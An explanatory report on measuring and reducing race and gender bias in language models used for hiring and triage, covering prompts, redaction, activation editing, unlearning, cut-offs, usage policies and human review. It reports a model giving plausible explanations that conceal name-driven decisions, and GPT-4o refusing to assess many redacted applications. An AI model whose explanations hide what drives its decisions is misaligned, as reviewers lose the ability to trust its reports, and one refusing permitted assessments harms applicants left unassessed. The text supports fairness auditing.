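Anyone who can write a prompt can easily add a sentence telling the model to ignore race and sex, but the evidence that this works is poor.

*Bias after Prompting* gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which of the two people the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations of the text, and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models.

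The correlation shows that the pattern across occupations persisted, but it does not measure the size of the bias. Suppose a model leans 60 points male for carpenters, 20 points male for cooks and 40 points female for nurses. If a prompt cuts these to 30, 10 and 20, the bias has halved but the correlation is exactly 1. Similarly, Llama 3 70B's average lean fell from 22 points to 10, while the correlation was 0.94. The correlation also does not show that the bias measured first caused the bias measured later, and the paper does not claim that it did.

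The researchers then tried several prompts meant to reduce the bias. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy is measured on sentences with only one correct answer.

| Prompt | Average lean (points) | Accuracy | Correlation with the original pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8 | 94.9% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| Request to remove bias from a first answer | 29.6 | 93.6% | 0.97 |
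| Neutral placeholders first, then the real terms | 5.7 | 90.3% | 0.69 |
| Reversed stereotypes, such as "most drummers are women" | 9.3 | 96.0% | −0.47 |

The placeholders worked best on this model, though they reduced its accuracy somewhat, but in the other three models the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. The negative correlation in the last row means that the model now tended toward the opposite bias. An employer could hardly use that prompt anyway, because it relies on giving the model false information.

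An instruction that works in a simple test can fail in realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names and pronouns on about 110 real résumés from people in information technology and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. In the simple test, the four open-weight models had racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points.

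The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's public careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap in these three commercial models. Telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back, although that test used an older version of Claude Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the careers page's passages about diversity, which might have explained the direction of the gaps, made little difference.

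The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. One of these résumés listed an engineering degree and a long career in military IT. The model recommended an interview when the name on it was Tamika Williams, describing the skills as transferable, but rejected the same résumé when the name was Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will not notice the problem.

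Instructions can also change how many people a model accepts. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, measured how much a model's decisions on identical profiles varied with the race suggested by the name, on a scale from 0 to 50. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its score for hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. A statement opposing affirmative action lowered the score to 0, but only because the model then rejected everyone. Several prompts made Llama 3.2 3B accept nearly everyone. Both models are very small, and larger ones may be less likely to fail this way. This failure is easy to check for by comparing the overall acceptance rate with and without the instruction.

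More capable models don't necessarily follow such instructions either. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format from 1 to 10. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female names. The versions with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. With an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, the gap was 0.14 points, a reduction that could be due to chance. The gap grew in Llama 3.3. The team tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

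An employer that wants to rely on an instruction should run a paired test with the whole prompt it will use, including the company description and any limit on how many people to accept. It should also run the same test without the instruction, to see whether the instruction changes the results.

### Removing names and other identity cues

If a model's output still depends on an applicant's name, the employer can remove the name before giving the model the application. Hoffstedde's team used an open-source program from OpenAI that finds personal details in text and replaces them with a placeholder. The program found every name, and the female advantage fell by 0.135 points, which was almost all of it.

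This result was nearly guaranteed, because the male and female versions differed only in the name, and removing it left two identical prompts. The experiment shows that the software can find Japanese names and that the models had been responding to them, but not how much bias would remain in real applications that contain other clues to gender. The models also gave different scores to the two identical prompts in 17% of pairs, even at a temperature of zero, and removing names does not address that instability.

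GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to assess 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered a safety filter. An employer whose software treated a refusal as a rejection would have turned those applicants away without assessing them. Giving every applicant the same ordinary name instead of a placeholder might prevent these refusals, but Hoffstedde and colleagues did not test this.

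Karvonen and Marks tested whether models would respond to a clue that ordinary redaction leaves in place. They took anonymised résumés and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. Some résumés named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. When the prompt included Meta's company description, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, despite the anti-bias instructions.

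A college can signal prestige or region as well as race. To limit the first two signals, the researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing and matched them by city, with one of each kind in Washington and one of each in Atlanta. Their best evidence that race was involved comes from an edit to the models' internal activations. They had built the edit from other text to neutralise the models' representation of race, and it also reduced the gap between colleges.

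Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that other clues in anonymised résumés, including languages, hobbies and volunteering, can affect the outcome. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, where the candidate's name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, these details accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap between men and women. The rest came from the gendered descriptions, which redacting the name line would not have removed.

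Redaction is still worth doing when names affect the decision and the job doesn't require them. The employer can check whether it works by changing the clues that remain, such as a college or a club, and counting how many decisions change. A test that changes only the names will always pass, because redaction has already removed them.

### Editing internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it to the next layer. Models often represent a concept, such as whether a name sounds male or female, as a direction in the space of these numbers. Someone who can run the model on their own computers can find that direction and remove the differences along it. Karvonen and Marks used a version of this method called affine concept editing.

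1. Run the model on many texts that suggest one group and many that suggest the other, and record the average activation for each group at every layer.

2. Subtract one average from the other. The result points from one group towards the other. Karvonen and Marks divide each number in it by that number's standard deviation, so that the most variable numbers don't dominate, and then scale the whole to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.

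3. Measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. Halfway between the two results is the midpoint, *b*.

4. Whenever the model produces an activation *v*, move it along *u* until it reaches the midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

This invented example uses two numbers per activation and leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The average is (8, 6) for White names and (4, 3) for Black names. The difference between them is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *u* = (0.8, 0.6). The White average lies at 8 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 10 along this direction and the Black average lies at 5, so the midpoint is 7.5.

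Suppose the same résumé produces (7, 9) under a White name and (3, 6) under a Black one. Their positions along *u* are 11 and 6. The edit moves the first back by 3.5, subtracting (2.8, 2.1), and the second forward by 1.5, adding (1.2, 0.9). Both become (4.2, 6.9), so the later layers receive the same input for both names. The edit doesn't change anything the model represents at right angles to *u*.

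In a real model, the activations for two names also differ in other ways, and the direction for race may carry other information. The edit can therefore leave some bias and damage other abilities. Setting every activation to zero along the direction, instead of to the midpoint, worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. One likely reason is that zero can be far from any value the later layers normally receive, as in the example, where both groups' averages are well above zero.

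Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and every token. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the company descriptions and the demand for top candidates. They had found the directions using short synthetic texts, so the edit also worked on material quite different from those texts.

The table shows two kinds of side effect. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. The acceptance rates are from the tests with realistic company details.

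| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The paper attributes the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting the bias. That is plausible for Mistral, but the rise of 13.5 points in Gemma-3 12B looks too large to explain this way. If Black and White candidates are equally numerous, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower rate increases the average by only 6 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 6. The edit probably also raised this model's acceptance rate for candidates in general, so an employer using it would need to set a new cut-off.

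An ability test has to be large enough to detect the losses that matter. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) edited activations to reduce dialect bias and found no evidence that the models' general abilities had declined. But its MMLU test had only 500 questions and a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it could easily have missed most of the losses in the table.

Other edits have transferred less well. Nguyen and Tan found the part of the activation that represented race and replaced its value for each applicant with the average across applicants. This reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37 to 57%. An edit they built for university admissions also helped with hiring, but changing the format of the admissions prompt could make it fail. It isn't clear whether Karvonen and Marks did better because of their method or because their models were roughly ten times as large. Either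 way, a company should retest an edit whenever it changes the prompt.

*GGSS* (2026) compared two methods in models that take pictures as well as text: an activation edit and an instruction not to let a person's apparent race or gender affect the answer. The instruction reduced bias in some cases and increased it in others, while the edit reduced it in every model tested.

An edited model may also start refusing or failing to answer some questions, which can distort its bias score. Suppose a model gives biased answers to 30 of 100 questions. If an edit makes it stop answering 20 of those 30, its measured bias falls from 30% to 12.5%, though it hasn't become fairer on the questions it still answers. The distortion can also make bias look worse. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), more than half of the apparent increase in bias after an edit disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the mix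 of questions the model answered. Testers should report how many questions the model answered before and after the edit, and compare its answers on the same questions.

Equal decisions don't prove that the underlying association has gone. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied models that treated mortgage applicants equally. The models' decisions reversed when the researchers amplified an internal representation of race.

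### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to stop making a particular association, which permanently changes its weights. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) used questions about money and work, such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as possible answers. On average, Llama 3.1 gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.78 and the other 0.22, a gap of 0.56.

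Their training program minimises a total made up of four terms:

*L* = −λ₁*L*(unlearn) + λ₂*L*(learn) + λ₃*L*(gap) + λ₄*L*(norm)

Each λ is a positive number that sets how much its term counts.

| Term | What it measures | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn | The negative logarithm of the stereotyped answer's probability | Makes that answer less likely, because of the minus sign in front |
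| Learn | The negative logarithm of the opposite answer's probability | Makes that answer more likely |
| Gap | The squared difference between the two probabilities | Brings them closer together |
| Norm | How far the model's predictions on neutral questions have moved from those of the original | Protects its general abilities |

Ordinary unlearning has no gap term and can easily go too far, because the unlearn term keeps rewarding a lower probability for the stereotyped answer even after the two answers are equally likely. The gap term penalizes any difference between the two probabilities. It is about 0.31 when they are 0.78 and 0.22, 0 when they are equal, and about 0.96 when they are 0.01 and 0.99, so overshooting to that point brings a larger penalty than the original bias.

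In the experiment, training without the gap term reversed the stereotype almost completely in two models. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 0.81 to 0 in Gemma-2 and from 0.71 to 0.01 in Phi-3. A routine quality check would have missed this, because the models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before. With all four terms, the gap between the two answers fell to between 0.03 and 0.09 in all three models.

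The improvement was smaller on questions from other sources. Phi-3's gap fell by 93% on questions like those used in training, but only from 0.63 to 0.60 on CrowS-Pairs, a standard test of social stereotypes. Llama's fell from 0.62 to 0.43 on the same test. Anyone buying a model that has undergone unlearning should ask for results on questions that the developer didn't use in training.

The team then checked whether unlearning made decisions fairer. They used three public datasets to predict whether people in Utah had a job, whether American adults earned more than $50,000, and whether credit applicants in Germany were good risks. In one version they fed the model's embeddings into a simple classifier, and in the other they fine-tuned the model. The table shows results for the fine-tuned model, with and without unlearning first. Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between the shares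 of men and women who received the favourable prediction.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 | Gemma-2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 5.1 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| Income | 30.8 → 30.3 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 |
| German credit | 5.0 → 11.8 | 10.7 → 7.8 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

Across both versions and three measures of fairness, unlearning improved 47 of 54 results. Most improvements were small, and the paper's tests of statistical significance were based only on the number of improved results, not the size of the improvements. A smaller gap between groups also doesn't always mean better predictions. In the employment data, 51% of men and 41% of women had a job, so a perfectly accurate model would show a gap of 10 points. Comparing error rates avoids this problem, and those gaps also narrowed in eight of the nine fine-tuned cases.

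The credit results are the largest but the least reliable. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people, about 70% of them good risks, so approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. The fine-tuned models were right 64 to 68% of the time, with or without unlearning. No lender should use a model that is less accurate than approving everyone, even if it treats men and women equally.

Unlearning reduced the gaps in error rates between men and women more when the team also added a copy of each training record with the person's sex changed. For employment predictions from Llama's embeddings, the gaps added up to 26.8 points. Unlearning alone reduced this total to 25.8, the extra records alone to 26.2, and the two together to 16.7. When the team used only one correction, the model could probably still learn the association from the source they had not corrected, as in the occupation experiments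 by Steed and colleagues.

The method requires retraining all the weights, which needed one or two data-centre processors for these fairly small models. A developer can then reuse the corrected model for many tasks, whereas the extra records doubled the training time for each task. Arzaghi and colleagues tested only associations with men and women. Covering race, age or disability would require new questions and tests, and a developer can write questions only for stereotypes that somebody has thought of.

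### Separate cut-offs for each group

If a model gives scores, its user can change the cut-off instead of changing the model. Suppose a hospital treats patients as urgent when their score is above 0.6, and this catches 45 of 50 urgent patients in one group but only 35 of 50 in another. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.5 might catch 45 in that group too, but it would also mark more non-urgent patients as urgent. The hospital needs to know each patient's group when it makes the decision and have enough past outcomes to set both cut-offs.

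This corrects differences in error rates between groups, but not arbitrary decisions about individuals. GPT-oss-120b often changed its decision when the applicant's name changed, but it had almost no average gap between groups. It would therefore need hardly any adjustment, and its decisions would remain just as arbitrary.

Using different cut-offs also means treating people differently because of their group, which discrimination law often forbids. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that did this with a model's résumé scores would have to argue that they don't come from such a test. Changing the cut-off for everyone avoids this problem, and may narrow the gap if the bias mostly affects candidates near the old cut-off.

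### Using an interface or holding the weights

A customer who can use a model only through an interface can still change the input and decide what to do with the output. Besides using instructions, redaction and cut-offs, the customer can submit each application several times under names from different groups and average the scores. If every application is submitted under the same set of names, the applicant's real name can't affect the result. This method needs no placeholder for the name, and the customer can see how much each score depends on the name. But it multiplies the cost of each decision and doesn't remove the effect of colleges or hobbies, and none of these studies tested it.

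The customer can also choose a different model, which may help more than any prompt. In Hoffstedde's baseline test, GPT-4o favored women most strongly, while Llama 3.3 had no clear preference.

A company that holds the weights can do all of this, and can also edit activations, unlearn associations and fine-tune. It can compare the corrected model with the original at every layer and keep the version it tested indefinitely. If a customer uses a model through an interface, the vendor may update or retire it, and a correction for the old version may be useless or harmful for the new one. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap differed from one OpenAI model to the next. An employer that had lowered its cut-off for everyone, or rewritten its prompt, to suit one model would have had to start again with its successor.

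A company that holds the weights must run the model on its own or rented computers and employ people who can change it safely. It is also limited to models whose developers release the weights, and these may judge applications less well than the best commercial models. A small employer will rarely find this worthwhile. It can instead ask whether the vendor has edited the model and request paired-test results from before and after the edit, together with acceptance rates and accuracy on the employer's own kind of job. If the vendor won't supply them, the employer can still run the paired test on the finished system through the interface.

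## Limiting what a model is used for

An organisation can also reduce harm without changing the model, by limiting which decisions it affects and how much depends on its output. The usual procedure has nine steps.

1. Write down the intended use and the excluded uses, so that staff don't apply a tool approved for one decision to another.
2. Choose whether the model will summarise, flag, rank, recommend or decide. This limits the damage a wrong output can do by itself.
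3. Limit the inputs and the population to those the tests cover.
4. Set the pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can lower them to fit.
5. Run the model silently beside existing practice, to find its errors before they affect anyone.
6. Release it in stages, so that problems with how staff use it affect few people.
7. Monitor the results by group, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people.
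8. Retest after every change to the model or the prompt, since the old results may no longer apply.
9. Decide in advance what will make you stop and who can give the order, and give the people affected a way to appeal.

Most of this is professional advice. Experiments have tested only parts of it, mainly how people respond to a model's recommendations.

### Intended uses and model cards

A statement of intended use lists the task, users, population and conditions for which someone has tested and approved a system. Listing the excluded uses is just as important, because the most likely misuse is usually similar to the approved use. For example, a hospital that lets staff draft triage notes with a chat model should say whether they may also ask it how urgently a patient needs care.

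Developers publish similar statements in model cards, short documents that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. A card lists a model's intended and out-of-scope uses and gives test results for different groups. In its card for CLIP, OpenAI put every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not, and advised against even experimental image search without testing for the particular task. A card can warn against a use but can't prevent it, and developers built CLIP into many products anyway.

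A developer also can't foresee every use, so the customer needs its own statement of how the model may be used. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about whether the task is legitimate and whether the data suit it, which a team answers in writing before it builds a predictive tool. The case for such documents rests on professional judgment, not on trials showing that they prevent misuse.

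### What developers' usage policies require

Developers that sell access to a model can also restrict its use by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers all require some human involvement in consequential decisions.

| Developer | Date of current text | Rule on consequential decisions |
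|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2026 | A qualified person must meaningfully review each recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone acts on it. The customer must tell the person affected that AI produced it |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | No automation of high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, housing and medicine without human review |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | No decisions with a consequential impact on a person without appropriate human oversight. Customers must test continuously and control use beyond the intended purpose |
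| Google | December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas without human supervision |

Anthropic's rules are the most specific. They list the screening and ranking of job candidates, priority in triage, and eligibility for public benefits, and they require a reviewer with the training or experience to judge the output. They also ban some uses even with human review, including suggesting whom the police should arrest or whom a prison should release early. The previous version applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, which seemed to leave out an employer that ranked applicants internally.

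The current policy makes an exception for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as granting a public benefit, which a customer may act on without review. This gets help to people sooner, but if the model approves one group less readily than another, that group will wait longer for a human decision. The policy also exempts internal summaries that aren't themselves the recommendation.

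Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its health models for developers, lists automated decisions in healthcare and employment under a ban on content intended to mislead, so it is unclear how far the prohibition on those decisions extends. The item does not mention human supervision.

None of the four general policies requires customers to compare error rates between groups, so a hospital could comply with all four and never learn that its model misses emergencies more often in women than in men.

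Compliance is also hard for developers to check. OpenAI required customers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring. Anthropic also monitors use, and may warn customers or suspend their access. Such monitoring can detect a request to rank applicants, but it won't usually show whether anyone reviewed the ranking afterwards. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated and human checks for misuse, and its examples include fraud and privacy violations but not unsupervised decisions.

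Developers have published little about how they enforce their use policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that 10 of 14 developers disclosed general information about enforcement, and only seven disclosed whether they give customers a reason for enforcement actions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy. These figures are two years old, but customers should still assume that nobody else will check whether their human review takes place.

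### Choosing the model's role

If a model only summarises, a person makes the decision, but the summary can still influence it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared models' summaries of résumés under names from different groups. In one pair, GPT-4o-mini linked a candidate's background to a job's "collaborative and innovative environment" under one name and to its "collaborative and communicative aspects" under another. The two scored 0.97 and 0.06 on a scale of how strongly the text presents someone as taking charge. This pair was chosen for its large difference, and the size of the gap between such similar phrases may reflect the scoring method as much as the summaries. Still, a recruiter who sees only one summary can't tell that the wording would have changed with the name.

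A flag's effect depends on what staff do with it. If a flag can only move a patient up the queue, a false alarm takes up some of a nurse's time. In the VA's review of contracts, a flag marked a contract for cancellation, so a false alarm could deprive a hospital of a service it needed. It is safer to use a flag to prompt extra help or a second look.

Using a model to rank résumés gives it more influence than it seems to, because reviewers may never read the ones near the bottom. If the model instead recommends a decision on each résumé, a person still decides, but may simply follow the recommendation.

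### Whether human review is enough

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how a biased model's advice affects human reviewers in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 575 people online and got usable data from 528. In each task, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

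Participants did the first task without advice. In the next three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI model. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Share of participants' choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
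| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Never White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real embedding models, and participants' choices reproduced it almost exactly. Participants showed detectable resistance to the advice only when it favoured the same group every time, and even then they followed it about 90% of the time.

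Having a low opinion of the advice did little to protect participants from its influence. Even among those who rated the recommendations as poor, advice that never favoured White candidates cut the share of choices favouring them by about 45 percentage points for well-paid jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

The experiment doesn't show that people would accept a plainly bad recommendation. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice, and the model never recommended the unqualified candidate. But a bias based on names matters most when candidates are close, and a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time has no way to notice it. Each participant also saw each kind of advice only once. A recruiter who used the same system for months might spot the pattern, or might come to trust the system more.

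Studies of diagnosis fill part of this gap, because they include advice that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The results show that expertise only partly protects radiologists from wrong advice, but they don't predict how radiologists would do with a real product, because the suggestions were staged and often wrong.

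Advice can also help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (probably meaning ten times the odds). Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

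Whether advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that nurses are right 80% of the time alone, 95% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The advice has to be right in more than

(80 − 40) / (95 − 40) = 73%

of cases to improve their decisions. If it is right in 85% of cases overall, the nurses' accuracy rises to about 87%. But if it is right in only 65% of cases for one group of patients, their accuracy for that group falls to about 76%. A trial that reported only the average would show a benefit, although the system had made care worse for some patients.

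### Designs that reduce deference

Some experimental evidence supports asking reviewers to think before they see the model's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's help. In some designs, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the system's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a busy department may be tempted to switch them off.

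Explanations alone are less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they don't consistently reduce deference and can increase trust in wrong advice. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, models gave plausible reasons for opposite decisions on the same résumé.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status. The paper reports that taking it first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about status by 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The effect also concerned which candidates people favoured for which jobs, not how closely they followed the model. An employer shouldn't rely on such a test to protect recruiters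 from biased advice.

An organisation can test whether its review works by having reviewers record one decision before they see the model's output and a final one afterwards. It then counts how often they changed their minds and checks whether the changes were improvements. A low rate of disagreement means little by itself, because the model may be accurate or the reviewers may not be paying attention. The organisation can tell which by adding some practice cases with deliberately wrong recommendations. In the grants case, neither Fox nor the government could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT, which is good evidence that nobody was really reviewing its answers.

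Reviewers can't see bias in single cases, so they also need to see the totals for their decisions, broken down by group. This is professional advice that none of these experiments tested.

### Testing before release

Measurements support limiting the population a model is used on. The gender classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained was less accurate on outside collections than on images from its own source. Likewise, a hospital that tests a model only on adults should not assume anything about how well it works on children. Limiting inputs can protect people by removing a name that affects the result, but it can also remove facts the decision needs, as when the VA's program read only the start of each contract.

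Setting pass marks in advance is standard practice in clinical trials. A team that has spent a year on a system will find arguments for accepting a gap of 12 points unless it has already agreed on a limit of 10. But a mark chosen in advance can still be a bad one. Young and Matthews's 5% limit on changed triage levels was too low for models whose answers already varied more than that at random. Teams should measure this random variation in a short trial run before they choose pass marks.

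In 2022, Jethro Kwong and colleagues reported on a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. They tested it in a silent trial, in which staff could not see the model's output. In earlier tests it had scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but in the silent trial it scored 0.50. The infants' ages, the side of the blockage and the format of the images had all changed since the team collected its original data. After the team corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. This is only one model, but the silent trial revealed a failure that the earlier tests had missed, while no child's care depended on the model's output.

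A staged release, in which one ward or recruiting team uses the system first, is meant to show how staff respond to the output, which a silent trial can't do. The organisation learns more if it switches the system on and off in randomly chosen weeks, because it can then compare decisions made with and without it. Few organisations do this, and the evidence for it is indirect. The radiologists' results show how much people's decisions with advice can differ from those they would have made alone.

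### Monitoring, stopping and appeals

Once staff act on a model's output, the outcomes become harder to interpret. If a nurse treats a flagged patient early and the patient recovers, the flag will look like a false alarm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats such systems as interventions, which change outcomes as well as predicting them. To address this, clinicians can judge whether a flag was right from the patient's condition on arrival. They also need to check a random sample of unflagged patients to find those the model missed.

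Monthly figures for a small group are mostly noise. If a model misses 30% of urgent cases and a group has 25 such cases a month, the monthly miss rate will commonly range from about 12% to 48% by chance alone. Running totals over several months are steadier, but a single serious error still deserves immediate investigation.

Good evidence supports retesting after every change. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names. Karvonen and Marks found that changing only the prompt, by adding a company's description of its culture, can have a larger effect. A customer should therefore ask the vendor for a fixed version of the model and notice of any change, and keep a set of test cases to rerun.

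The conditions for stopping should specify a numerical threshold, a person with the authority to act on it and the procedure staff will follow once the model is off. A hospital that has cut the nurses who used to do the work can't really stop using the model.

An appeal lets someone correct an error that the organisation's own checks have missed. OpenAI and Google offer appeals to customers who have lost access to a model, but not to applicants or patients whom a customer has turned down. Applicants and patients need to know that a model was involved, which is one reason for disclosure, and they need someone who hasn't already approved the model's output to decide their appeal. Appeals are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong, because many people never learn of a bad decision about them or lack the time to object.

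### A scope statement for a triage assistant

This example concerns an imaginary emergency department with 60,000 adult visits a year. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | After a nurse has recorded level 3, 4 or 5, the model flags adults who may need level 1 or 2 |
| Excluded uses | Lowering a patient's level, sending anyone home, suggesting a diagnosis or treatment |
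| Role | Flag only. A nurse reassesses each flagged patient within ten minutes and decides the level |
| Inputs | Complaint, nurse's notes, vital signs, age and sex, but not name, race, address or insurance |
| Population | Adults who are not pregnant |
| Correct answer | A patient was urgent if they needed resuscitation, emergency surgery or intensive care within 24 hours |
| Pass marks | The model flags at least 65% of the urgent patients and at most 5% of the others. The share of urgent patients it misses differs by less than 10 points between those who need an interpreter and those who don't |
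| Release | Silent trial, then one shift in randomly chosen weeks, then the whole department |
| Stopping | The nurse in charge can switch it off at any time. The department must switch it off if a six-month total fails a pass mark, if the vendor changes the model, or if nurses place 15% more urgent patients in levels 3 to 5 than before |
| Appeal | Any patient or relative can ask for an immediate reassessment by a different nurse |

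The last stopping condition checks whether nurses have become less careful because they expect the model to catch their mistakes.

Nurses put 50,000 patients a year in levels 3 to 5, and 1,000 of these turn out to be urgent. If the model flags 700 of the urgent patients, along with 5% of the other 49,000, it produces 3,150 flags a year, or nearly nine a day, of which about two are correct. The staged release will need to test whether nurses keep responding promptly to flags that are usually wrong.

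Next, the department works out how long the silent trial must last. Of the 1,000 urgent patients, 200 need an interpreter. The number required in this smaller group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*k* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares missed in the larger and smaller groups, and *k* is how many times larger the first group is. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold.

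The department expects the model to miss 30% of urgent patients who don't need an interpreter, and *k* is 4. To detect a rate of 40% in the other group, it needs

7.85 × (0.21/4 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 230 patients

which would take nearly 14 months. To detect a rate of 45% it needs only 105 patients, or a little over six months. It chooses the shorter trial and accepts that it may fail to detect a gap smaller than 15 points. With this sample, chance alone would produce an apparent gap of 10 points or more about one time in twenty, so the pass mark isn't unreasonably strict.

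In the trial, the model misses 29% of urgent patients who don't need an interpreter (122 of 420) and 44% of those who do (46 of 105). The gap is 15 points, with a plausible range from about 4 to 25, so the model fails. The missed patients' records show that this is probably because nurses had often written their notes before the interpreter arrived, and the notes left out symptoms that the patients described later.

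Releasing the model for everyone except patients who need an interpreter would deny those patients a real benefit, because the model had identified 56% of the urgent patients in this group whom nurses had missed. Instead, the department has nurses complete their notes with the interpreter by phone and begins a new silent trial. Until that trial ends, a nurse reassesses everyone who needed an interpreter and is still waiting after 30 minutes, which helps these patients whether or not the model ever passes.

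### Refusing a use

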